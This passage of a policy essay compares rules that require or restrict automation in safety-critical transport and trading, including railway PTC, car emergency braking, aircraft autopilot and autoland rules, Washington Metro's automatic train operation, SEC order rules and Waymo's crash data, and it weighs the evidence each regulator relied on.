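Many railroads could not meet that deadline. Congress extended it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that qualified. On 29 December 2020, the FRA announced that PTC was working on every line where the law required it. The work took twelve years and, by the FRA's 2018 estimate, cost roughly $14 billion.

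When Congress passed the Act, it already had an official analysis that the FRA had published in 2004. *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck* (Ellig and Horney, 2016) examines that analysis in detail. The FRA compared two hypothetical systems, a simpler one added to existing signalling and a more ambitious one that would replace it. The ranges below cover both.

| FRA's 2004 estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
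| Initial cost | $1.2–3.7 billion |
| Maintenance, per year | $182–551 million |
| Fewer railway accidents, per year | $35–96 million |
| Savings for railroads, per year | $299 million–$1.3 billion |
| Better service for shippers, per year | $371 million–$2.5 billion |
| Less road traffic, per year | $363–699 million |

Even the lowest estimate of maintenance costs alone exceeded the highest estimate of savings from prevented accidents. PTC's total benefits exceeded its costs only because the analysis included large commercial gains, such as better use of track and fuel. The railroads disputed most of those gains, and the FRA declined to endorse its consultant's estimates. No one had measured how well PTC worked on a large scale, either. The FRA told its contractor to design one system to be 85 per cent effective and the other 98 per cent, then used those targets to calculate the benefits.

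The analysis behind the FRA's 2010 regulation was even less favourable, with estimated costs 20 times the safety benefits, but by then the agency had no power to refuse to issue the regulation.

Ellig and Horney, writing for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, argue that Congress never did the work expected of a regulator. They found almost nothing in the hearings and committee reports about the size of the safety problem, other ways of reducing it or the costs and benefits of each option. One witness told a committee that human factors caused 38 per cent of all train accidents. Another said they caused 91 per cent of head-on, rear-end and side collisions. Both figures could be correct, since the second covers only some types of accident, but Ellig and Horney suspect that the second figure led members of Congress to expect too much from PTC.

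Their criticism of the process is convincing. The NTSB's recommendations could not make up for its flaws, because an investigator who asks what would have prevented a collision will often recommend an automatic brake regardless of cost. Congress could also easily overlook the cost, because its budget office estimates effects on federal spending and revenue, and the railroads would pay for most of PTC.

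The decision may still have been rational. Safety estimates based on past accidents may give too little weight to a rare disaster, such as a chlorine release in a city, and the Act mainly covers lines that carry passengers or toxic gas. Passengers and people living beside the track also can't protect themselves from a distracted driver. But these considerations would have to be worth a great deal to close a 20-to-1 gap, and Ellig and Horney found no sign that Congress tried to value them.

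The commercial gains might have closed the gap, but the Act made them harder to obtain. A more advanced system, communications-based train control, could have increased capacity and saved fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service, no US railroad was installing it in 2018, because it cost more and would have made the deadlines difficult to meet. Congress therefore hurried railroads towards a system with a weaker economic case.

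PTC also cannot prevent most railway deaths. In the ten years to February 2016, 95 per cent of the 7,695 people killed were trespassers or died at level crossings. Only 75 passengers and 181 railway workers died, and not all of them in collisions or derailments. Such small numbers make the results since 2020 hard to assess, because a few years without a major crash could be luck. The failure counts from 2023 measure only how often PTC was unavailable at the start of a journey, so they can't show how many accidents it prevented.

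### What the car standard requires

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision. It warns the driver, applies the brakes if the driver does not, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently. In 2021, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles. The agency did so in May 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which covers cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded.

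Most new cars already had some form of AEB. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to install it, and about 90 per cent of new light vehicles had it by 2022. The manufacturers met the last target in 2026, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, the insurers' road safety institute that helped broker the promise. But the promise set a low standard, because a system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 mph in just one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph.

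The federal standard is much more demanding. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires AEB to operate between about 6 and 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between about 6 and 45 mph for a pedestrian. In track tests, the car must not touch the target. It must stop short of a stationary car from any speed up to 50 mph without help from the driver, and up to 62 mph if the driver also brakes. It must also avoid pedestrian dummies in daylight and in the dark.

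NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives two main reasons for going beyond the voluntary promise. First, most deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 25 mph, the highest speed the promise covered. Second, pedestrian braking protects people outside the car, so the regulator could not be sure that buyers' demand would spread it as quickly as braking for vehicles ahead. The second reason is stronger in principle because it would hold even if every buyer were well informed.

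### Switching AEB off and overriding it

Manufacturers may not install a control whose only purpose is to switch off AEB, except in vehicles owned by law enforcement agencies. AEB may switch off as a side effect of another function, such as a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive, but it must normally come back on the next time the driver starts the car.

Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade body, asked NHTSA to allow an off switch for automatic emergency braking (AEB). They said drivers might need one on racetracks, in parades, or when a kayak on the roof might confuse the sensors. Volkswagen also supplied data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where the rules permit such a switch. Drivers had switched AEB off on fewer than 0.005 per cent of more than 12 million trips, and had done so more than ten times in only 0.2 per cent of the cars.

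NHTSA rejected the request in November 2024 because American roads and driving habits differ from European ones. That reason is weak, since the agency had no American data to contradict the European figures. But those figures do little to help the manufacturers either. If drivers hardly ever use the switch, banning it would cause little inconvenience, even though allowing it would also do little harm.

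The standard has no provision on whether a driver may cancel automatic braking once it has begun by steering or pressing the accelerator. Many cars now on sale treat a hard press on the accelerator or a sharp turn of the wheel as a sign that the driver has taken over, and release the brakes. A car that stopped braking for a driver who kept accelerating could still pass the standard's test, because the test driver lifts off the accelerator within half a second of the warning unless cruise control is on. The law thus prevents drivers from switching AEB off for a whole journey but leaves manufacturers to decide how much control drivers have in an emergency.

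### Benefits, false alarms and feasibility

NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. Most cars would need only better software, but about 5 per cent would also need a radar as a second sensor. NHTSA estimates the total cost at $354 million a year, or between $550,000 and $680,000 for each life saved when injuries are converted into an equivalent number of lives. The transport department considers it worth spending up to $11.6 million to save a life.

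Unlike PTC in 2008, AEB had a record in ordinary use. IIHS estimated that it halved the rate at which equipped cars ran into the vehicle in front, and that the pedestrian version cut pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent. Because these systems were built before the standard existed, the figures support automatic braking in general better than they support NHTSA's particular requirements. NHTSA based those requirements on track tests and on estimates of how injuries vary with impact speed.

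The manufacturers' main objection was that cars could not yet meet those requirements reliably. No car in NHTSA's 2020 research had passed every test. In 2023, the best car hit a braking vehicle in three of five runs, at about 5 km/h or less, but avoided every other collision. The Alliance pointed out that fewer than half the cars tested had avoided the vehicle ahead in every run at 40 mph, and that none had consistently avoided pedestrians in the dark at about the same speed. It asked NHTSA to pass cars that succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. Toyota and Volkswagen wanted contact below 10 km/h to count as a pass.

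NHTSA refused both requests. Federal law allows it to set standards that force manufacturers to develop better technology, so it did not need to show that existing cars already complied. It noted that the car that did best in its tests cost less than the average new car and had not been designed for the standard. The share of cars that avoided a stationary target in every IIHS test run at 43 mph had also risen from 10 to 56 per cent in one model year. NHTSA calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause one more death and 2,192 more minor injuries a year.

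The Alliance did win one correction, to a test in which a pedestrian dummy moves out from behind a parked car. It calculated that a narrow vehicle normally had 0.35 seconds to detect the dummy and start braking, but only 0.15 seconds if the permitted positioning errors all reduced that time. NHTSA checked the calculation, agreed that the test was harsher than it had intended and changed the set-up.

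False alarms are a more serious problem for the regulator's analysis. To avoid a collision from a higher speed, a car must start braking earlier, when it is harder to predict whether a pedestrian will step out or the car ahead will stay in its lane. Manufacturers warned that needless braking would become more common and cause rear-end collisions. NHTSA conceded that it lacked the data to estimate how often false alarms happen. It assumed that the standard would not change their frequency, so it left them out of its estimates of costs and benefits.

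The standard includes two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used in roadworks. NHTSA chose the two scenarios it thought most common and accepted that they could not cover everything. It plans to deal with other faults through investigations and recalls, as it has with existing systems, so drivers will discover some of them on public roads.

This gap is real but probably not decisive. NHTSA estimates the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, so harm from extra false alarms would have to cancel about 94 per cent of the benefits before the standard's costs exceeded them. The manufacturers offered no evidence of harm on that scale. Frequent needless braking could still undermine the standard by leading drivers to distrust AEB or override it when braking is needed.

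### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

On 17 January 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. Three days later the new administration ordered agencies to re-examine recent rules, and the court put the case on hold at the end of February. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case was still on hold in April 2026.

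On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light in preliminary tests. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. Despite the announcement's title, the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule.

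Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the group found the decision "particularly confounding" because the transport department is hurrying to get self-driving cars onto the road, and those cars also rely on automatic braking. According to NHTSA's figures, each year of delay could lead to as many as 362 deaths, though fewer if many cars meet the standard early, as the agency predicted in 2024.

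The new test results support the manufacturers on timing. In 2024, NHTSA extrapolated from one very good car and one year of rapid improvement, and progress since then has apparently been slower. But the results don't weaken the evidence that AEB prevents crashes. A regulator could respond by easing the hardest tests while keeping the deadline for the rest.

### Two kinds of evidence threshold

Congress required both PTC and AEB, so neither the FRA nor NHTSA could have refused, but it gave NHTSA more discretion. When Congress mandated PTC after a disaster, it specified the accidents to prevent, the lines to equip and the deadline, although no one had yet run a compatible system across several freight railroads. It left AEB's performance requirements and timetable to NHTSA, which weighed costs and benefits and could draw on years of data from cars already on the road.

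The same cost-benefit test would give very different results for the two rules. The transport department values a life at $11.6 million. At that value, preventing all 256 passenger and worker deaths in the decade to 2016 would have been worth about $300 million a year, or $6 billion over twenty years, which is less than half of what PTC cost to install. This estimate leaves out injuries, damage and toxic releases, but it also includes deaths that PTC could not have prevented. The AEB standard passes the test easily, even if NHTSA's estimates contain large errors.

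Neither agency measured how often the system is right when it and the driver disagree. This matters less for PTC than for AEB, because dispatchers and signals have already determined where the train must stop, and the computer only enforces that decision. A driver who is about to pass a red signal has usually missed it or misjudged the braking, rather than decided to go on, so PTC will nearly always be right if its data on the track and the brakes are accurate. An AEB system has to detect what is in the road and predict what it will do next, and the driver may have seen something that the sensors missed.

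Mistaken braking also does different harm in trains and cars. When PTC stops a train needlessly, the signals keep following trains at a distance, and the main harm is delay. A car that brakes hard for no reason may have another car two seconds behind it, whose driver had no warning. This difference justifies letting a car's driver cancel the braking while denying a train driver the same power, even though the economic case for AEB is much stronger than the case for PTC.

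## Rules that restrict manual control

Under PTC, a person drives the train until it comes too close to a limit. Other rules assign the routine work to the machine and specify when a person may take over. The best example in aviation concerns holding an aircraft level.

### Flying a thousand feet apart

Controllers used to keep aircraft above 29,000 feet at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. In 1997, aviation authorities began to halve that distance to fit more aircraft into the same airspace and save fuel, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. The arrangement, called reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), increased the number of usable levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet from seven to 13.

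A smaller gap leaves less room for error, so the law regulates the equipment. The US regulation, eCFR's *Operations within airspace designed as Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum Airspace*, bars anyone from flying a US-registered aircraft at these levels unless the aircraft and its operator comply with a technical appendix. That appendix, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix G to Part 91*, requires two independent altitude measurement systems, an alarm for departures from the chosen level, and an automatic altitude control system. In most designs, the control system must hold the aircraft within 65 feet of its level in calm air. The altimetry may generally be wrong by up to 200 feet. If the lower of two neighbouring aircraft were too high by both allowances and the upper one too low by both, they would still be 470 feet apart.

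The instruction to keep the automatic system switched on comes from an advisory circular, the FAA's *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019), and not from the appendix. Under the circular, the system must be "operative and engaged" during level cruise, except when the pilot has to disconnect it, for example because of turbulence or to retrim the aircraft. A circular is guidance, and this one uses "must" both for legal requirements and for whatever a system needs to work properly. Airlines that apply for authorisation have to submit their RVSM procedures, so the instruction probably binds their pilots mainly through company manuals.

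If the automatic system fails, the pilot tells the controller "Unable RVSM due equipment" and normally asks to leave the airspace. The pilot then flies by hand, which needs more room, so the controller restores the old 2,000-foot gap or separates the aircraft horizontally.

Lobel calls this a "humans-out-of-the-loop" rule, under which pilots give up the controls when aircraft fly closer together. A pilot in steady cruise may not hold altitude by hand merely from preference, but the autopilot decides nothing that a pilot or controller would dispute. Pilots and controllers choose the level, and the autopilot holds it. The crew compare the altimeters about once an hour and take over when the autopilot can't hold it. Lobel also writes that aviation relies on the autopilot in harsh weather, whereas the FAA gives turbulence as a reason to disconnect it. Because the rule restricts manual control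 of only one narrow task, it is little help in deciding whether a machine should prevail over a person on a question of judgement.

The regulation sets an unusually clear evidence threshold. It states the required accuracy in feet, the FAA requires continuing checks of how well aircraft keep their height, and operators must report any altitude error of 300 feet or more. None of these requirements compares the autopilot with a human pilot, but there is little serious doubt that an autopilot is better at holding a set altitude for six hours.

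### Landing in fog

Pilots approaching a runway in poor visibility follow a radio beam down to a decision height, where they must climb away unless they can see the runway or its lights. Category II approaches lower that height from the usual 200 feet to as little as 100. The US equipment list for these approaches, in the version on CustomsMobile, accepts either an automatic approach coupler, which steers the aircraft along the beam, or a flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer. A pilot may therefore fly the whole approach by hand.

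In Category III, which covers still thicker fog, airlines normally need an automatic landing system, though regulators have approved some operations in which the pilot lands by hand using guidance projected onto a head-up display. For the lowest visibilities, the automatic system must be able to keep working after part of it fails. If a part fails above a set height, commonly 100 or 200 feet, the crew abandon the landing. Below that height, the system's remaining channels complete the landing, because handing over to a pilot who can't see the ground would be worse.

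For ordinary flying near the ground, the law restricts use of the autopilot instead. The FAA's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Autopilots* (2014) revised the heights below which crews of large aircraft may not use it, partly to accommodate more capable systems. The regulator bases its rules on whether equipment is accurate enough for a given manoeuvre, not on a general preference for automatic control, and has changed them as the equipment improved.

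### Washington's trains lose and regain automatic driving

Washington's Metro has shifted control of its trains between automated systems and human operators. The trains used to drive themselves between stations with an operator in the cab. In June 2009, one train ran into another near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed a faulty track circuit, according to WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow* (2025). The circuit had failed to detect a stationary train, so the signalling let the next one keep moving. Metro then banned automatic driving.

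Metro has two automatic systems. Automatic train protection detects trains, keeps them apart and limits their speed. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within those limits and stops it at platforms. The ban removed ATO, but the faulty circuit belonged to train protection, which operators also depend on when driving by hand. An alert operator might still have spotted a stationary train sooner, so manual driving was a sensible precaution while engineers checked the circuits, but that was a poor reason to continue it for fifteen years.

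Some operators ignored the ban on automatic train operation (ATO), since the button that started it still worked. In March 2023, one ran a Silver Line train automatically, out of curiosity and to rest their hands, and overran a station by one and a half cars. A year later, another went through seven stations in automatic mode. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024) describes both cases and reports that, in the first, the control centre missed the display showing that the train was in a forbidden mode.

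### How the safety commission agrees to a change

WMATA, the transit authority that runs Metro, could not end the ban alone. Its safety regulator is the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an independent body whose members are appointed by Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia. The commission selects some projects for in-depth review, and WMATA may not put these into passenger service without the commission's "concurrence".

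WMATA first identifies hazards, tests the equipment and trains staff under its own safety certification plan. It then sends the commission a notice and the supporting documents. Commission staff check the documents and watch tests and training, and the commission then concurs, attaches conditions or declines. The commission continues to monitor the project and can suspend service, withdraw equipment or impose fines.

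The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Annual Report on WMSC Operations and the Safety of the WMATA Rail* (2026) explains that the commission's concurrence means WMATA has properly carried out its own certification process. The commission does not have to find that the machine drives better than a person. Its concurrence lifts a prohibition on automatic train operation but does not require anyone to use it, and WMATA's own rules determine who drives.

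| Lines | Commission's decision | Automatic service began |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Concurred 9 December 2024 | 15 December 2024 |
| Green and Yellow | Declined 3 April 2025, concurred 20 May | 23 May 2025 |
| Blue, Orange and Silver | Concurred 12 June 2025, with six conditions | June 2025 |

Starting automatic train operation (ATO) on one line, while operators drove trains manually on the others, gave the commission a record of how ATO performed with passengers aboard, which documents could not provide.

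### Fewer red signals passed, more platforms missed

In April 2025, WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) presented the case for expanding automatic operation to the authority's board. Since December, no Red Line train had passed a red signal without permission, while trains on the manual lines had done so three times. End-to-end journeys on the Red Line had also fallen from 70 minutes to 66. The signal figures matter more than the time saved because passing a red signal can cause a collision, but they are based on very few events. If the Red Line carried a third as much traffic as the other lines together and had the same risk, about one such event would be expected on it, and chance alone would produce none about 37 per cent of the time.

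Stopping at platforms went much worse. A station overrun happens when a train stops beyond the marker at the end of the platform and cannot let passengers on or off. By the start of April the Red Line had had about 220 since automation began, according to WTOP's *Even more automation could be coming to Metro, but with a hefty* (2025), against 144 on the entire system in 2023. WMATA's own count was 212 by 5 April:

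| Period | Overruns in manual driving, all lines | Overruns in ATO, Red Line |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December–15 January | 24 | 84 |
| 16 January–15 February | 24 | 69 |
| 16 February–15 March | 25 | 46 |
| 16 March–5 April | 17 | 13 |

WMATA presented the same results as 99.97 per cent accuracy over 674,249 automatic stops, or one overrun in about 3,200 stops, which a passenger would rarely notice. But WMATA also estimated that Metro makes 1.15 million stops a month, which implies that manual trains overran about once in 40,000 stops over the same period. On that estimate, trains under ATO overran about twelve times as often as manual trains, though ATO was improving fast.

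The commission and WMATA disagreed about whether overruns were a safety problem. The commission feared that a train running past the platform could hit track workers or equipment, and that passengers might be unable to get out in an emergency. WMATA replied that the Federal Transit Administration does not require operators to report overruns, that other transit agencies do not treat them as safety events, and that the protection of track workers does not depend on whether a train is driven manually or automatically. WMATA's argument has some force for an overrun of a few feet, but about 38 per cent of the overruns were by three or more cars, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*.

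### The April hold and the cancel button

On 3 April 2025 the commission declined to let Metro extend ATO to the Green and Yellow lines, mainly because Metro had been unable to determine whether the overruns were isolated or systemic, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Minutes* (2025). The commission did not order the Red Line back to manual driving. FOX 5 DC's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns* reported that David Mayer, the commission's chief executive, wanted to give Metro a chance to study and solve the problem. Keeping one line automatic was a reasonable compromise, because returning to manual driving would have ended the data collection and perhaps brought back red-signal overruns.

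Human error was partly to blame. Metro identified two buttons as potential causes, one that cancelled the next station stop and one that stopped ATO. Operators were using the first incorrectly. Cancelling a stop that the train should make results in a false override. On 31 December 2024 Metro told operators not to press the cancel button, and to press the other only if the train lost its programmed stop or was still going faster than 20 mph at a marker near the end of its approach. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) confirmed that instructors were teaching this. In March Metro began disabling the cancel button, and the commission later demanded a timetable for disabling it on every car.

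Equipment errors unrelated to the buttons caused other overruns, including 46 at Judiciary Square station, more than a fifth of the Red Line's total. Equipment on the newest cars, the 7000 series, misread the markers that indicate where trains should stop. Metro also found that its 2024 correction to those cars' antennas had been compromised. It has not published how many overruns were caused by operators and how many by equipment, so the improvement after December cannot be credited to the new instructions alone.

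The commission concurred on 20 May, after Metro set up a committee to review every overrun, supplied schedules for the remaining repairs and agreed to check that staff followed the rules. The commission was also right to reject Metro's goal of 99 per cent stopping accuracy as a safety threshold, because at 1.15 million stops a month, Metro could meet that goal with 11,500 inaccurate stops.

The hold delayed the Green Line by about six weeks. In the first ten days after the restart, the Green and Yellow lines had 25 overruns, compared with 40 on the Red Line at the same stage. Then ATO reached the Blue, Orange and Silver lines, and overruns rose again. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) lists 538 across the whole system from January to late October 2025, compared with 111 in the same months of 2024. An earlier commission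 document lists 155 by 1 October 2024, so the baseline is uncertain, but overruns at least tripled on either figure.

More testing of the kind Metro did beforehand would probably not have revealed the overrun problem. Its trial runs on the Green Line covered just over 1,300 station stops. At the Red Line's rate, that many stops would produce fewer than 0.5 overruns on average, so a trial with no overruns was the most likely result. Only large-scale service could reveal the problem, which is a strong argument for transferring authority one line at a time and for having a regulator that is willing to halt the rollout between lines.

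### Where operators still drive by hand

Under Metro's draft plan for automatic train operation, manual driving remained the safest mode when trains in both directions share one track, when work crews are on the line, when weather makes the rails slippery, when trains are in yards or on the short tracks where they turn round, and when no passengers are aboard. The rulebook now requires operators to switch to manual before they enter a section where trains share a track. When an inspector checked five trains on such a section in August 2025, all five had switched, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025).

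These conditions are a sensible guide to what the machine lacks, such as information about where people are working. They also leave routine driving to ATO, so operators get less practice even though they still have to drive in the unusual situations where their skill matters most.

The 2026 results partly support that worry. Metro had 12 red-signal overruns in 2025 and 11 in the first half of 2026, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026). The commission considers the increase statistically significant, though with counts this small, chance could still explain part of it. Either way, the return of ATO to every line has not eliminated overruns, and WMATA had cited preventing them as ATO's main safety benefit.

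Both cases that prompted inspections arose in fallback modes. In March an operator near Huntington station failed to get permission before entering a mode for moving without speed commands from the track. In February an operator near West Falls Church, running with train protection switched off, exceeded the 15 mph limit that then applied. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) looked at four other trains on which controllers had allowed operators to switch off protection two days before the February overrun. On three of them, controllers had failed to impose the speed limit or to have passengers leave. The inspector also found that the rulebook contradicted itself about how much clear track such trains needed.

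These cases suggest that Metro's procedures for driving without the automated system need as much attention as the system itself, though they do not show what share of all red-signal overruns happens in fallback modes.

Trains also still overrun stations. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission still considered overruns "a significant safety concern" in March 2026, and its *Minutes* (2026) attribute them to braking, software, track conditions and the way staff operate the trains. The 7000-series cars had run little in automatic mode before the system-wide start, so engineers had to learn about their behaviour during passenger service.

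Metro officials have nevertheless advanced a plan that could let computers take full control of one line, as Associated Press' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026) reported in October. In 2025 Metro estimated that full automation would cost roughly $5.6 billion, including about $2.1 billion for platform doors. Stopping accuracy would then matter far more than it does now, because each train's doors would have to line up with the platform doors.

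### Stock markets that favour automated quotations

US securities law restricts manual work less directly, by denying manual quotations a legal protection. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules for the national stock market. Its order protection rule, Rule 611, requires trading venues to have procedures designed to prevent "trade-throughs", in which a venue executes an order at a worse price than another venue is displaying. The rule protects only automated quotations. A quotation counts as automated only if the venue displaying it can immediately, without human intervention, execute an incoming order against it and cancel any part it cannot fill.

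Suppose one exchange offers a share at $10.00 and another at $10.02. If the $10.00 offer is automated, the second exchange normally may not sell at $10.02 until someone has taken the better offer. If a person on a trading floor has to accept each order by hand, the $10.00 offer is still lawful, but the second exchange may ignore it and sell at $10.02.

The SEC's rationale was speed and access. An older rule had protected both manual and automated quotations, so a fast electronic market could have to wait for a floor trader elsewhere while the price moved or the offer disappeared. The new rule automates only the response to an order and leaves the price to whoever is trading, so the SEC did not need to show that computers set better prices than people.

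Two of the five commissioners voted against Regulation NMS, partly because they thought investors should be free to prefer a fast trade to the best displayed price. One of them, Paul Atkins, became the SEC's chairman in April 2025. That September the SEC held a public discussion on whether to keep the ban on trade-throughs, and the rule's future has been in doubt since.

A second SEC rule, the 2010 market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), requires automation at brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so. Before an order goes out, the broker's systems must automatically reject it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The rule ended "naked access", in which customers traded under a broker's name without passing through the broker's checks. The SEC reasoned that computers could send thousands of orders before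 anyone noticed an error, so a person reviewing the trades afterwards would be too late.

Knight Capital, a large trading firm, showed the danger on 1 August 2012, when its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The following year the SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, in its first case under the rule. The rule, which still applies, lets the broker's staff set and revise the limits, but a trader cannot simply insist on sending an order that the system rejects.

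## Self-driving cars and the evidence needed to restrict human driving

Most of the rules described so far govern trained professionals doing narrow tasks. A law restricting human driving would take an everyday activity away from ordinary people, and no country has passed one. The idea is now worth taking seriously because one company's driverless cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles in American cities, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance.

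### Lobel's right to automation

Lobel proposes "the right to demand and the duty to deploy" automation wherever it outperforms people. In some circumstances, the law would go further and prohibit human intervention. Lobel argues that lawmakers judge machines by their failures in absolute terms and hardly ever ask how often people fail at the same task. The essay blames this partly on psychological biases, such as a preference for whatever is already in place and a tendency to overrate one's own performance. Its remedy is to compare machines with people along six axes:

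1. performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
2. scalability and access
3. opacity, or how well anyone can explain a decision
4. traceability, or how easily investigators can find failures
5. prospects for learning and improvement
6. liability

On cars, Lobel calls the path towards mandating AI "both inevitable and responsible". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that the public would not accept self-driving cars that were merely a lot safer than human drivers. Lobel thinks being a lot safer should be enough, and approves of the California governor's 2023 and 2024 vetoes of bills that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks.

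Lobel's list of axes is useful, but it is not a legal test because she doesn't specify how much better the machine must perform, how to weigh the axes or what procedure to use for deciding. Driverless taxis probably do well on traceability because they keep detailed sensor records, but they do badly on access in any town without them. Lobel also leaves open who holds the right and against whom, although a passenger who demands a driverless taxi is making a very different claim from a pedestrian who demands that other people stop driving.

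Lobel also relies on a federal estimate that human error accounts for 94 per cent of serious crashes. That figure does not measure how many crashes automation would prevent, because a machine may fail in the same situations or make new mistakes. Estimating that number requires comparing the crash records of automated and human-driven cars.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis. Waymo says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes, including many minor ones that most people wouldn't report to the police. It is harder to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. Waymo's researchers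 construct that benchmark in four steps.

1. They take police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and the types of road Waymo uses, and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo's own rate counts each of its cars that crashes, so the human rate must do the same.
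3. They raise the human figure for injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32 per cent of them to the police. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.
4. They give more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of a city where Waymo drives most.

Waymo's crash rate should be compared with local benchmarks, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 on the Phoenix one. A national average would make Waymo's record in San Francisco look worse than it should.

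The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. The main one, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same method to nearly five times the distance. The expected and actual counts below are calculated from the percentage reductions and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals assume that crash counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and that the human benchmark is exact.

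| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

A 94.8 per cent reduction in serious crashes, equal to 55 fewer crashes, implies about 58 expected and three observed. With so few crashes, a fleet with the same underlying risk might by chance have had one or seven. The interval covers the long-run averages that could plausibly produce three crashes, from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by 58 puts Waymo's serious crash rate between 1 and 15 per cent of the human rate, so even the unfavourable end of the interval is a reduction of about 85 per cent.

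The result also holds under some unfavourable assumptions. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming the injury, and marks the others as unknown. If three serious crashes were missing from the count for this reason, the reduction would be 90 per cent. Without the correction for unreported injury crashes, the expected number of these crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82 to 74 per cent.

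### An independent check

A company measuring its own product has an interest in the answer, so the best corroboration comes from IIHS, the insurers' road safety institute. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the federal reports from every self-driving company and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driverless, over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76 per cent if the researchers classified every crash correctly.

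The institute's results vary much more by city than Waymo's. It found 76 per cent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84 per cent fewer in Austin. The figures cover different years and outcomes, since a reportable crash may involve only a dented door. For injury crashes alone, the institute found an overall reduction of 81 per cent, almost exactly Waymo's figure.

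If a law based its evidence threshold on all reportable crashes, Waymo would clearly have met it in Phoenix, but the result in Austin would have been inconclusive. A threshold based on injuries would be much easier to meet in both cities. Injuries are the better measure because a restriction on driving would be meant to prevent them. But the legislature would have to choose the measure before seeing the results, or each side could pick the one that supported its position.

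### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. A formula called the rule of three can be used to estimate the shortfall. If fatal events happen at an average rate *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). That chance is 5 per cent when *rn* = 2.996, so after *n* miles without a death one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

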